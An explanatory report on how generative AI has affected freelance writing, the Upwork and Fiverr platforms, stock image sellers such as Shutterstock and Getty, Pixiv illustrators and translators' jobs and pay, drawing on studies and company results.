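### Experience counts for less and price for more

Hui and colleagues found that, within the same occupation, freelancers with better client feedback and a stronger record lost more contracts and more earnings. They had expected skill to offer some protection. The losses were probably larger for these freelancers because ChatGPT improves a weak writer's work more than a strong writer's. A client who used to pay extra for a writer with excellent reviews may see little reason to do so once cheaper writers produce text that is nearly as good.

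This is compatible with the finding by Teutloff and colleagues that jobs aimed at less experienced freelancers fell the most, because they measured jobs and Hui and colleagues measured people. Suppose beginners do 100 simple jobs and 20 difficult ones, and experts do 80 difficult ones. ChatGPT then eliminates 40 of the simple jobs and helps beginners win 50 of the difficult ones instead of 20. Although only simple jobs disappeared, beginners' total falls by 8%, from 120 to 110, while experts' total falls by 38%, from 80 to 50.

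Qiao and colleagues also found that experienced translators seemed more likely than less experienced ones to leave the platform. Their leaving may be a sign of hardship, but they may also have had clients elsewhere or a better chance of finding other work.

Siddiq and Zhang tested directly whether clients now care less about who does the work. They divided the information clients can see on a freelancer's profile into self-description, credentials (such as education and past jobs), reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate. For each quarter, they fitted 16 statistical models, one for every combination of these four, to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get. They averaged how much each kind of information added to the prediction.

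After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the first three fell by 7.8% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. By the last year of the data, the decline had reached 10.1% and the rise 1.8%.

The 7.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method splits predicted demand into four parts that must add up to the total. When demand for exposed work fell by 7.0%, the parts together had to fall by roughly that much. The rise for price is more telling because it went against the overall fall, but it is small, and price had already been moving before ChatGPT, by about a seventh as much. Two other results support the idea that clients now treat freelancers as more interchangeable. In exposed work, the advantage of a strong profile shrank, and clients shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

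For a writer, this means ten years of experience still help, but a low rate helps more than it used to. Yiu and colleagues found that skilled freelancers adapted in a similar way, making a smaller share of their bids on jobs worth more than $1,000.

### Freelancers in Bangladesh and Kenya

Freelancers in poorer countries have long competed mainly by charging less per hour. Latif points out that AI could undercut them, since a chatbot is cheaper still. But AI can also help these freelancers compete. Yiu and colleagues found that the number of people bidding for software and data work rose most among international freelancers, who may have used AI to get around poor English or a lack of formal training.

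Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen reported both. Eleven of the sixteen thought it was mainly replacing other people, such as beginners, people who did only basic tasks, or people in another line of work. One web developer said that AI had been very bad for graphic design and content writing but that there was still plenty of web work.

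Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but clients and competitors have the same tools, so the work looks easier and its price falls. A freelancer named Sajjad Hossain said that his community once had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, and that people now charged one to three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then design templates and AI. He had left graphic design for academic writing, even though ChatGPT had hurt writing work in general, which suggests that freelancers don't always know which fields are safer.

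Israt Jahan, who works in online marketing, described clients who offered less than she asked and told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Such a client may never use AI for the job, but the threat is enough to lower the price. A study that counts jobs would miss this loss because the job still goes to a person.

These interviews show how prices can fall, but not how often they do. Only three of the 30 interviewees directly described pressure on prices. Most of the 30 were students. All needed an active profile to take part, so the interviews excluded anyone AI had already driven out of freelancing.

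Latif studied freelancers in Nairobi, where the essay-writing trade had also shrunk, and tried to predict the effects task by task. Latif's model covers writing, transcription, virtual assistance, and web and software work. It scores each on how much AI changes the work and how much that change threatens people's income. The scores for change are high for all four, but the scores for threat to income are lower and vary, partly because AI also speeds up freelancers' unpaid tasks.

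Freelancers' hourly earnings depend heavily on how much unpaid work they do. Suppose a writer spends 20 hours a week on paid articles, for $200, and another 20 looking for jobs and writing proposals. She earns $5 an hour. If the price of articles falls by 25% but AI halves her unpaid time, she earns $150 for 30 hours, which is still $5 an hour. But her weekly income is $50 lower unless she can fill the spare ten hours with paid work.

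That may be difficult when other people can also write proposals faster and each job gets more bids. In Latif's survey of 52 Nairobi freelancers and 20 follow-up interviews, respondents reported tougher competition. Those who had adapted their skills and used AI strategically worried less about losing work, much like the Bangladeshi freelancers who expected AI to replace other people.

### Upwork and Fiverr in 2026

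Upwork and Fiverr take a share of what clients spend, so a large enough loss of work should reduce their revenue. Their revenue didn't fall for about three years. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Fiverr (2025) said that AI-related work and more complex projects were raising its marketplace revenue. Fiverr's revenue for all of 2025 grew 10.1% to $430.9 million. Upwork's revenue grew by an average of 5% a year over the three years to autumn 2026, according to FinancialContent's *Upwork's (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026).

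Fiverr and Upwork are both now shrinking. By July 2026, Fiverr had cut its forecast, Globes reported in *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). The latest figures come from Upwork (2026) and FinancialContent, Edgeman's *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, which gives Upwork's second-quarter client count.

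| | Upwork | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | $185.6m (−8%) | $90.9m (−15.8%) |
| Active clients | 763,000 (−4%, Q2) | 2.4 million (−25.8%) |
| Yearly spending per client | $5,418 (+8%) | $373 (+12.9%) |

Fiverr's total revenue understates the decline of its marketplace because it includes "services" such as AutoDS, a set of software tools for online shops, which grew. Marketplace revenue fell by 24.7%, to $55.4 million. Upwork expects its decline to get steeper, with revenue in the last quarter of 2026 about 12.8% below a year earlier.

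Both companies emphasise that the average client is spending more. This can happen without any client spending more. Suppose eight clients spend $100 a year each and two spend $1,000. The average is $280. If four of the small clients leave, the average rises to $400, but total spending has fallen from $2,800 to $2,400. At Fiverr, a 25.8% fall in buyers and a 12.9% rise in spending per buyer mean that total spending fell by about 16%:

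0.742 × 1.129 ≈ 0.84

There is some growth in larger jobs, though. Upwork had 7% more contracts worth at least $100,000 than a year earlier, and Fiverr's projects of $1,000 or more grew by around 15% in both programming and graphic design, its strongest categories for such work.

The disappearing jobs are small, as we would expect from the studies of writing. Fiverr's finance chief attributed the loss of buyers mainly to a drop in cheap, simple work and to changes in online search. Upwork had estimated that about 10% of its clients' spending was on work more exposed to automation, and said in August 2026 that this spending was shrinking faster than it had expected.

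That tenth seems too small to account for the whole decline. Clients spent $966 million through Upwork in the second quarter, $36 million less than a year earlier. Spending on work related to AI grew by about $15 million over the year, so spending on everything else must have fallen by about $51 million. A tenth of the earlier total is about $100 million, so the exposed work would have had to shrink by half in a year to explain the whole loss. That is possible for "About us" pages but seems too much for the whole group.

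Google's AI Overviews may well explain part of the platforms' decline in 2026, though they came too late to explain the fall in writing jobs in 2023. Upwork says that fewer people now reach it through Google, and Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, told investors, "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem." Kaufman has good reason to prefer this explanation, because Fiverr can advertise for new customers but can't make clients want articles that a chatbot will write for free. Upwork also expected the labour market to stay weak.

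Some of the lost work has come back in another form. Upwork reports that clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. The quarter before, it reported 22% growth in AI-related work, so the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. PYMNTS reports that clients also hire people to finish what AI has started, for example by turning AI-written code into a working website or improving a machine translation. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer in Bangladesh, told Hasan that clients often build 60–70% of a project with AI before they get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it.

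## Stock image marketplaces before and after AI images were admitted

Freelance job posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived, but many businesses that need a picture license a stock image instead of commissioning one. The stock image market offers an unusually good test of AI's effects because one large marketplace allowed AI images in some parts of its catalogue but not others. The marketplace's sales grew, but its existing artists sold less.

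### How stock images are sold

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a stock image marketplace, which it does not name, with almost half a billion images and videos. A journalist writing about petrol prices, for example, might search it for a picture of a woman filling up a car. Customers pay for a monthly subscription that covers a set number of images, and the artist receives 33% of the price. If a plan costs $30 a month and covers ten images, each image the customer uses that month earns its artist about $1.

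All images cost the same, so a photographer who hired a model and travelled to a location can't charge more than someone who generated an image with AI from a typed description. The photographer also can't offer a discount to win customers back.

AI might plausibly replace these pictures. The journalist has already described what she wants in a few words for the search box, and much the same words will work as instructions to an image generator. She doesn't need a particular woman or petrol station, and she can judge the result at a glance. Buyers also prefer pictures that nobody else has used. In the study's data, 73% of images had never sold, so being able to make many cheaply helps a great deal.

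Some stock images are much harder to replace, such as news photographs, which have to show the actual event. Buyers also want to know that they can legally use a picture, and Goldberg and Lam regard this assurance as one of the main things the marketplace adds. They therefore think its customers are less likely than other people to generate their own images.

### AI images in some markets but not others

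The marketplace announced in December 2022 that it would admit labelled AI images, and began doing so about six months later. Mainly because of copyright worries, it still banned AI from "editorial" images, which show real brands or are meant for news.

Goldberg and Lam collected about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists under 1,841 search keywords, and treated each keyword as a small market. The ban applied to 395 of the keywords, which were brands such as Starbucks, and the rest were ordinary terms such as "tennis ball". Goldberg and Lam compared the two groups month by month using difference-in-differences.

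The labels are probably fairly reliable. The marketplace checks images for signs of AI, and if it catches an artist lying, the artist loses their account and all their images. Lying also doesn't bring a higher price.

The comparison group is imperfect. Before the change, 82% of new images sold under the brand keywords, compared with 24% under the ordinary ones. The two groups followed similar trends, which matters more for this method. But an artist who stops making images of tennis balls could start photographing Starbucks cafés, which would increase production in the comparison group and make the fall in ordinary images look too large. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with more weight on brand markets whose images looked least like the ordinary ones, and got largely consistent results.

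*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) has the latest estimates from this research. Admitting AI images raised the number of images produced by 136%, the number of active artists by 47%, and total sales by 82%. But for images made without AI, production fell by 15%, the number of artists by 29%, and sales by 28%.

### How the market grew while its earlier suppliers lost

The table below shows the estimates on a scale where 100 is what each of these quantities would have been if the marketplace had kept AI images out. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

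| | Without the change | With the change, total | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images produced | 100 | 236 | 85 | 151 |
| Active artists | 100 | 147 | 71 | 76 |
| Sales | 100 | 182 | 72 | 110 |

AI images make 110 sales, of which 28 replace sales lost by other images and 82 are additional. About three-quarters of AI images' sales are therefore growth, but the share of sales going to images made without AI drops from 100% to 40%. AI can have both expanded this market and taken artists' work.

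The loss also seems to fall mainly on the artists who left. The 71 who remain make 72 sales, so average sales per artist are about the same as before. Not every remaining artist is necessarily doing as well, though, because in the 2025 version of the study, sales of images made without AI became concentrated among fewer artists.

We shouldn't put too much weight on calculations like these, because the estimates come from separate statistical models and add up only roughly. In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam averaged logarithms across keywords, so that a keyword with ten sales counted as much as one with a thousand. Suppose sales under one keyword rise from 10 to 30, while sales under another stay at 90. The model would estimate growth of

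√(3 × 1) − 1 ≈ 73%

but total sales have risen only from 100 to 120, or 20%.

This matters here because small markets grew faster. The 2025 estimates imply that, in the less crowded half of keywords, total sales rose by 63% while sales of images made without AI fell by 23%. In the more crowded half, total sales rose by 35% while sales of images made without AI fell by 38%. The marketplace therefore probably grew less than the average suggests, and its earlier suppliers probably lost more. Goldberg and Lam warn that niche markets are particularly at risk because AI production grew most there, but by this measure artists without AI lost more in larger markets.

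The growth in total sales is also less certain than the fall in sales of images made without AI. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when. For their main estimate, they assumed that every sale came in the month the image appeared, and found that total sales rose by 48%. The 39% in their introduction is the same estimate before conversion from logarithms. When they spread the sales over later months, in line with a sample they had checked twice, the growth dropped to 13%. The fall in sales of images made without AI hardly changed, going from 32% to 34%.

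Some of the growth may also have come from customers who switched from rival marketplaces because this one now had more pictures. Their purchases would add to its sales but not to total sales of stock images.

The new policy may not explain all of the artists' loss. In the six months after the announcement, when AI images were not yet allowed, the number of artists working without AI had already fallen by 16% and total sales by 11%. Artists may have left in anticipation of the policy, or customers may have started generating their own images of things like tennis balls, which was much easier than generating a usable photograph of a real Starbucks. The comparison can't separate these explanations, though both would be effects of AI.

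### Whether buyers benefited

Goldberg and Lam measured quality by training a program on images from before the change to predict which would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the program ranked the sold image higher about 72% of the time. In the 2026 estimates, quality rose by 10% overall and by 2% among images made without AI. The 2% rise suggests that weaker artists left. Goldberg says the same ("The good ones stay and the bad ones leave") in Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*.

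A measure of this kind gives higher scores to pictures that resemble those that sold in the past, so it might miss a fault that only AI images have, such as a hand with six fingers. Reassuringly, customers did buy AI images in large numbers.

The findings on variety changed between versions. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam concluded that AI images added variety. According to the 2026 abstract, AI images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value, while artists working without AI moved into niches. These findings could both be true if AI users were the first to make a certain kind of picture and then uploaded thousands of them.

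Buyers probably benefited, since they had more images to choose from at the same price and downloaded more of them, but it is harder to say by how much. A subscriber who pays for ten images a month and starts using nine instead of six spends nothing extra, so the additional downloads don't prove that the images are worth much more to her. Goldberg and Lam found no detectable improvement in the quality of the non-AI images that customers bought, and suspect that the number of AI images made good ones harder to find.

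Legal rules may have protected artists who make pictures of people, because an image of a recognisable person needs that person's permission, which is awkward when an AI image happens to look like someone. In the 2025 estimates, production of non-AI images fell by 17% in markets for pictures of people and by 23% in other markets, but sales of non-AI images fell by nearly a third in both.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

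Pictures on the art site Pixiv are free to view, and artists earn money from viewers who buy subscriptions, commissions and printed books. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, by Sueyoul Kim, Ginger Zhe Jin and Eungik Lee, examines what happened on Pixiv after the launch on 3 October 2022 of NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at anime and manga styles.

By November, about 22% of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, compared with only 4% of new comics, which need a consistent style. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

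Only about 0.5% of illustrators who were on the site before the launch went on to post mostly AI images. Newcomers posted nearly 90% of all AI images, and they averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

Over the following six months, established illustrators posted 10.1% less relative to comic artists. The decline was 14.3% among those who linked to sites where they sold their work, and 9.4% among the rest. It was largest, at about 15%, among the 1% who had posted most often. The least active half posted about 7% more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches, an explanation Kim and colleagues call speculative. They point out that earlier studies found declines of 21–38% among popular and professional artists, which would overstate the effect on artists in general.

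They tested two explanations for the decline. The first is that illustrators lost their audience. Bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures to their collections, fell by about 28–32% per illustration relative to comics. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, except two months earlier, when comics received unusual attention around a very large comics fair.

The second is direct competition. Many Pixiv artists draw characters from a franchise such as Pokémon, and AI users flooded some franchises much more than others. Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of new AI illustrations in each franchise by the monthly number of illustrations before the launch. Suppose two franchises each had 1,000 illustrations a month, and AI users then add 100 a month to one and 500 to the other. The fitted relationships imply that illustrators in the second franchise would get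 about 38% fewer bookmarks per post than those in the first and post about 6% less, on top of any effect common to both:

e^(−1.204 × 0.4) ≈ 0.62 and e^(−0.146 × 0.4) ≈ 0.94

The relationship with bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, which is good evidence that AI images drew viewers away. The relationship with posting is weaker (p = 0.075), so it is only suggestive evidence that artists posted less where the competition was stronger.

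The illustrators most exposed to AI also changed what they drew. They used fewer of the descriptive tags popular with AI users and spread their work across more franchises, much as the stock artists moved into niches.

On both sites, demand fell more than production. The stock artists made 15% fewer images and sold 28% fewer, while Pixiv's illustrators posted 10% less and received about 30% fewer bookmarks per post. Counting only artists' output would therefore understate their losses.

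### Getty Images and Shutterstock

The two best-known stock image companies are both in trouble, for rather different reasons. We might expect the opposite if admitting AI images makes a marketplace grow.

Shutterstock's revenue rose by 7% to $935.3 million in 2024, according to CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse* (2025), an opinion article on the website of a picture agencies' association. Part of the growth came from buying another company, Envato, and part from licensing its images to AI companies as training data. In the latest quarter, revenue fell by 33% to $173.9 million. The figures below come from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, except for the 2025 revenue, which is calculated from the percentage changes.

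| Shutterstock, third quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content revenue | about $195m | $158.1m | −19% |
| Data, distribution and services revenue | about $66m | $15.8m | −76% |
| Subscribers | 1,060,000 | 890,000 | −16% |
| Paid downloads | 111.7m | 90.9m | −19% |

Shutterstock's content revenue per download was about $1.74 in 2026, nearly unchanged from a year earlier. So customers were downloading fewer pictures, and the company wasn't cutting prices to keep them. The figures don't show whether the customers who left were generating their own images, using a rival or no longer finding the site through Google. In late 2024 the company still said it saw no "material displacement" of its traditional business by AI.

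More than half of the fall in total revenue came from the other line, which probably includes most of the training-data income. CEPIC puts that income at $104 million a year, though it dates the figure to 2023 in one place and 2024 in another. If the figure is for 2024, AI companies supplied about 11% of Shutterstock's revenue that year. Shutterstock expected this income to reach $250 million by 2027. CEPIC asked how long it could last, since an AI company that has trained its model may not need to pay again. The 76% fall is consistent with that concern, but a delay in signing a few large contracts could also explain it.

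Training data could become a steadier source of income if courts or legislators required AI companies to pay for it. Goldberg and Lam point out that American courts consider whether a new use harms the market for the original work. Their evidence that AI images replace other images should help copyright owners on that point, although it doesn't settle the other legal questions.

Getty Images, which also owns the cheaper site iStock, filed for bankruptcy protection on 21 October 2026. Its sales had barely fallen, so this is not a clear case of AI destroying a business. Revenue in the second quarter was $229.1 million, down 2.5% on a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026).

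The larger problem was debt. Getty owed about $1.46 billion, as described by Rijo (2026), in *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*. Two of its bond issues, $539.9 million at 11.25% and $264.7 million at 14%, cost about $98 million a year in interest:

539.9 × 0.1125 + 264.7 × 0.14 ≈ 98

That is about $24 million a quarter, out of an operating profit of roughly $32 million.

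Getty's failed merger with Shutterstock made this worse. Britain's competition regulator would approve the merger only if Shutterstock's editorial business was sold, and Getty abandoned it in July 2026, according to Everything-PR's *Getty Shutterstock Merger Ends After UK CMA Condition* (2026). Abandoning the deal cost more than $100 million, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026).

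In the same report, Getty's managers also blamed generative AI for a large drop in visitors from search engines, which made it harder for iStock to find new customers. They said AI had sped up the decline of Getty's business with advertising agencies, whose clients were already making more of their own pictures. But Getty Images (2026) reported growth in the larger parts of its business, which serve big companies. Managers have some reason to blame outside forces, but these managers also blamed the merger, which was their own decision.

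### Are the companies casualties?

Getty doesn't meet the definition of an early casualty, because it hasn't lost a large part of its demand. The whole company's fall of 2.5% is small compared with the 57% that Chegg's homework business lost in a year, though iStock alone may qualify. If the court approves the plan at a hearing on 14 December, the Getty family and the investment firm Koch Equity Development will take over the company, and Getty's shareholders will probably lose everything. Photographers should still be paid as usual.

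Shutterstock is a stronger candidate for a casualty of AI. Its downloads fell by a fifth in a year, and AI is an obvious possible cause, but there is less direct evidence that AI caused the decline than there is for Chegg.

There is much better evidence that artists who sold ordinary stock images without AI are casualties, because Goldberg and Lam could compare them with artists in markets closed to AI. The casualties' losses may never appear in a company's accounts, because a marketplace takes its share of the price whoever made the picture. It can replace a photographer's sales with an AI user's without reporting a loss.

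A marketplace is safe only while customers still want to choose from a catalogue. If they generate their own pictures, the marketplace loses its share as well. Shutterstock's falling downloads may be an early sign of this, but customers may instead have moved to another catalogue.

### Image generators and language models

This evidence concerns image generators, which are a different technology from the language models behind ChatGPT. The generator used on Pixiv was based on Stable Diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. Midjourney and NovelAI both launched their image generators before ChatGPT came out, so we can't use illustrators' losses to date when language models began to affect writers or programmers. The distinction has since become less clear to users because OpenAI added a much-improved image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025.

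Stock image markets are a better guide to the economic effects of language models than to their timing. They show what can happen when AI makes a product cheap to produce and buyers can easily compare the results. Newcomers, rather than established artists, supplied most of the AI images on Pixiv, so the people whose work AI speeds up will not necessarily be the ones who benefit. A market for short articles could change in the same way, with more articles, more writers and less work for the existing writers. But buyers can judge a picture at a glance, whereas an error in a translated contract may go unnoticed until someone relies on it, so buyers of text have more reason to keep paying a person they trust.

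## Translators' jobs, pay and surveys since 2010

Translators were competing with free software long before ChatGPT. In an essay for the foundation Convoco, Frey traces the competition back to Babel Fish, a free online service from 1997. Google launched Translate in 2006, released it as a phone app in 2010, and rebuilt it around neural networks in 2016–17. No other early casualty has such a long record. Translation is also a good test of whether buyers of text will keep paying a person they trust.

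The number of American translators kept growing for about a decade after the app came out, though more slowly than before. The number in regular employment then fell, mostly before ChatGPT's release. The largest losses reported since that release are in freelance work and per-word pay.

### Google Translate and local jobs

Carl Benedikt Frey, who had co-written the 2013 forecast that gave translators a 38% chance of automation, later studied what had happened to them. Llanos-Paredes and Frey divided the United States into 695 local labour markets and measured the use of Google Translate in each by how much people there searched for it. They found that translator employment after 2010 grew more slowly where use was higher.

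A simple comparison like this can mislead in both directions. People in an area with many new immigrants need more interpreters and also search more for Google Translate, which would hide any harm to translators. But if a hospital dismisses its interpreters to save money, its patients may turn to the app, which would then appear to have caused the job cuts.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use Google Translate but has no other connection with translators' jobs. To invent an example, suppose that hills delayed mobile internet in some areas, and that use of Google Translate there was 10% lower as a result. If translator employment grew by 7 percentage points more in the hilly areas, the estimated effect of each extra 1% of use is

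7 / (−10) = −0.7

percentage points of growth. The hospital's budget doesn't distort this estimate, because budgets have nothing to do with hills.

The method works only if the hills change how much people use the app, which researchers can check, and affect translators' jobs in no other way, which is largely a matter of judgement. For example, the estimate would be wrong if poor internet also kept away companies that hire translators.

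The instrument that Llanos-Paredes and Frey actually used supported their simple comparison, as did placebo tests, which repeat a calculation where there should be no effect. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of notes on the research, puts the effect at 0.7 percentage points less growth for each 1% increase in use, the same as in the invented example.

wxrks, a vendor in the translation business, published an objection to the study. Ordinary people look up Google Translate to read a web page, but the companies that buy most translation go through agencies and long-term contracts. This is a fair criticism of the measure. But a poor measure of use would normally make an effect look smaller than it is, so it doesn't explain why jobs grew more slowly where people searched more.

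A more serious problem is that translators can work from anywhere. If a company in Denver starts using Google Translate, the translator who loses the work may live in Miami, and the comparison would then count the loss in Miami instead of Denver.

*AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a study of online freelancing, avoids this problem by comparing languages instead of places. Google switched to neural networks at different times for different language pairs, and the study found that people bought fewer human translations afterwards, so translators were already losing work to better software five years before ChatGPT. The review *AI and jobs* puts the fall in purchases at 13–20% for "analytic", or regular, translation.

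Google Translate also seems to have reduced the demand for foreign-language speakers in jobs other than translation. Frey reports that areas that used it heavily had significantly fewer job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The declines were smaller in IT and engineering. Counts of translators would miss this loss, such as when an employer no longer needs a bilingual receptionist.

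Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied wages as well, but their published summaries give results only for jobs and language skills.

### Slower growth, then a fall

Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023 without widespread machine translation. Nobody lost these jobs, because they never existed. Official counts that include the self-employed rose from 58,400 interpreters and translators in 2010 to 78,300 in 2023, according to Lee, in *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, and the trade publication Slator. That is growth of 34%. With another 28,000 jobs it would have been

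(78,300 + 28,000) / 58,400 − 1 = 82%

or 4.7% a year instead of 2.3%. This is plausible for an occupation that had been growing quickly, but the comparison between areas shows only that some did worse than others. To get a national total, one has to assume something about how many jobs the areas with the least use lost. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) says that areas with higher adoption "experienced a decline in translator employment", which makes it easy to mistake slower growth for a fall.

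There has also been a real fall among employees. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak. The table checks this against official counts of employees, which leave out the self-employed. The counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and the editions for 2011, 2019, 2021 and 2023.

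| May | Interpreters and translators | Per 1,000 American employees (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 33,680 | |
| 2011 | 47,950 | |
| 2019 | 58,870 | 0.401 |
| 2021 | 52,170 | 0.371 |
| 2023 | 51,560 | 0.340 |

The last column uses the Bureau's local figures. In Salinas, California, 4.32 of every 1,000 jobs in 2023 were for interpreters and translators. This was 12.72 times the national average, so the average was 4.32 / 12.72, or 0.340 per 1,000 jobs.

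The number of employees grew by about 9% a year from 2007 to 2011 and by 2.6% a year from 2011 to 2019, then shrank by 3.3% a year until 2023. Each count has a standard error of about 3%, so chance is unlikely to explain a 12% drop in four years.

Interpreters and translators' share of employment fell by 15% between 2019 and 2023 because employment in the rest of the economy grew. A 20% fall by May 2025 would mean about 50,000 interpreters and translators among the 155.5 million employees in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). That is only about 3% fewer than in 2023, so the Financial Times figure fits the official ones well.

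The fall is weak evidence about ChatGPT, though, because about three-quarters of it had happened by May 2023. The Bureau also combines six survey rounds, spread over three years, in each estimate. If it kept the same schedule in 2023 as in 2025, only one of the six rounds behind the 2023 figure came after ChatGPT's release.

The pandemic probably explains some of the drop between 2019 and 2021, since it closed schools and kept people away from hospitals. But translators' employment didn't recover when total employment did, and older machine translation is a likely reason.

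Because these figures combine three years of answers, a sudden recent fall would also appear in them late. It should appear sooner in the number of freelancers. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures imply that about 25,100 interpreters and translators were self-employed in 2023 (32% of 78,300). According to the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*, about 20,300 were self-employed in 2024 (27% of 75,300). That is a fall of 19% in one year, while the number of employees rose slightly. A single year's change in such a small group may be noise, but we would expect this pattern if clients were cutting freelancers first.

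The Financial Times also cites the Online Labour Index, which tracks freelance marketplaces, where new translation projects fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. This figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline in freelancing. On the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied, translators took on 9% fewer jobs than they would have if their work had followed the same trend as construction designers' work. But that study covers less than a year after the release, and it follows individual translators, who can leave the platform or take other work. Freelance translation is probably an early casualty, but the evidence that salaried translation has also been one since ChatGPT's release is much weaker.

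The Bureau has become less optimistic. In a forecast published in 2017, it expected total employment, including the self-employed, to grow by 18% between 2016 and 2026, to 80,300, as Slator reported. It now expects 76,600 in 2034. It still forecasts slight growth, partly because it thinks computers can't yet match human translators in most cases.

### What happened to pay

The Financial Times reports that translators' pay relative to the average peaked around 2010, and that their typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy. The second claim is correct for mean pay. Interpreters and translators earned a mean of $66,360 in May 2025, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes official pay data, compared with $69,770 for all American employees.

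But a few very high salaries raise the overall mean, so the median is a better measure of typical pay. In May 2024 the median for salaried interpreters and translators was $59,440, 20% more than the $49,500 median for all American employees. In 2016 the difference was about 25%. Between 2019 and 2025 the median for interpreters and translators rose by 16.1%, compared with 24.5% in the middle occupation.

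### Interpreters are not translators

All these figures combine interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, and translators, who work with text. If translators made up half of the employees in 2019 and interpreters lost no jobs, the overall fall of 12% by 2023 would mean a fall of 25% among translators.

The Bureau doesn't publish separate counts, but it does publish figures by employer:

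| Employer | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | Change, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, including translation and interpreting agencies | 24,450 | 20,490 | 18,150 | −26% |
| Elementary and secondary schools | 9,130 | 9,710 | 10,270 | +12% |
| Hospitals | 5,760 | 4,990 | 4,520 | −22% |

Professional services account for 86% of the total fall. Schools, which presumably need interpreters more than translators, were hiring. We would expect this pattern if machine translation mainly took over written work.

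Hospitals fit this pattern less well, because much of their language work is also spoken. They may have replaced some staff with agencies that interpret by phone or video. If so, the agencies gained interpreters while their combined number of interpreters and translators fell, so they must have lost even more translators than the table suggests.

Interpreters also have some protection that most translators lack. Most states require court interpreters to have a certificate, and the Bureau expects video calls to increase demand for American Sign Language interpreters. Software that translates speech in real time could weaken interpreters' position, but the fall up to 2023 is not good evidence that it had.

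### From translating to post-editing

Many agencies that used to pay freelancers to translate now pay them only to post-edit machine translations, at much lower rates. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency had paid $5 per minute of video for translation and $1.50 for post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

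A lower rate doesn't have to mean lower earnings if the work goes faster. Suppose a translator can subtitle six minutes of video in an hour, which earns her $30 at the old rate of $5 a minute. At $1.50 a minute, she has to subtitle 20 minutes of video an hour to earn the same. If the machine's draft only doubles her speed, she earns $18 an hour.

Translators say that careful post-editing is often no faster than translating from scratch. Mark Rawson, who works between Chinese and English, said he has to read the original and the machine's version together, and called the work two or three times harder than translating. Julian Pintat, an English-to-German translator, described correcting an oil rig manual in which "scale" meant a mineral deposit. The machine had translated it as a musical scale in one place and a weighing device in another. According to an article that LeadingAge Ohio reposted,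 fixing such errors now makes up 95% of his work and often takes longer than starting afresh, and his income has halved.

The effect on translators' pay depends a lot on who controls the software. If the subtitler in the example used a machine draft privately, at the old rate, doubling her speed would raise her earnings to $60 an hour, though competition would probably lower that over time as other translators bought the same tools. She earns $18 an hour when the agency runs the same software and sets the price. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) similarly argues that the problem is less machine translation itself than how companies fit it into the work. It cites complaints that companies impose badly paid post-editing on translators through restrictive online platforms.

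*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that calling the job "fixing" implies that the machine's version is nearly finished, which helps justify giving the translator a smaller role. The label also hides decisions that only a good translator would notice, such as how to keep a joke that a correct subtitle can still miss.

Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and that less skilled people take on this work as experienced translators leave. The newspaper contrasts this with programming, where AI writes much of the code and leaves experienced developers with more of the planning and judgement. In translation, AI has taken over deciding how to say something in another language, which many people enjoyed, and left the checking. Which part of a job is left may therefore matter more than how much of it AI can do.

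### What surveys of translators add

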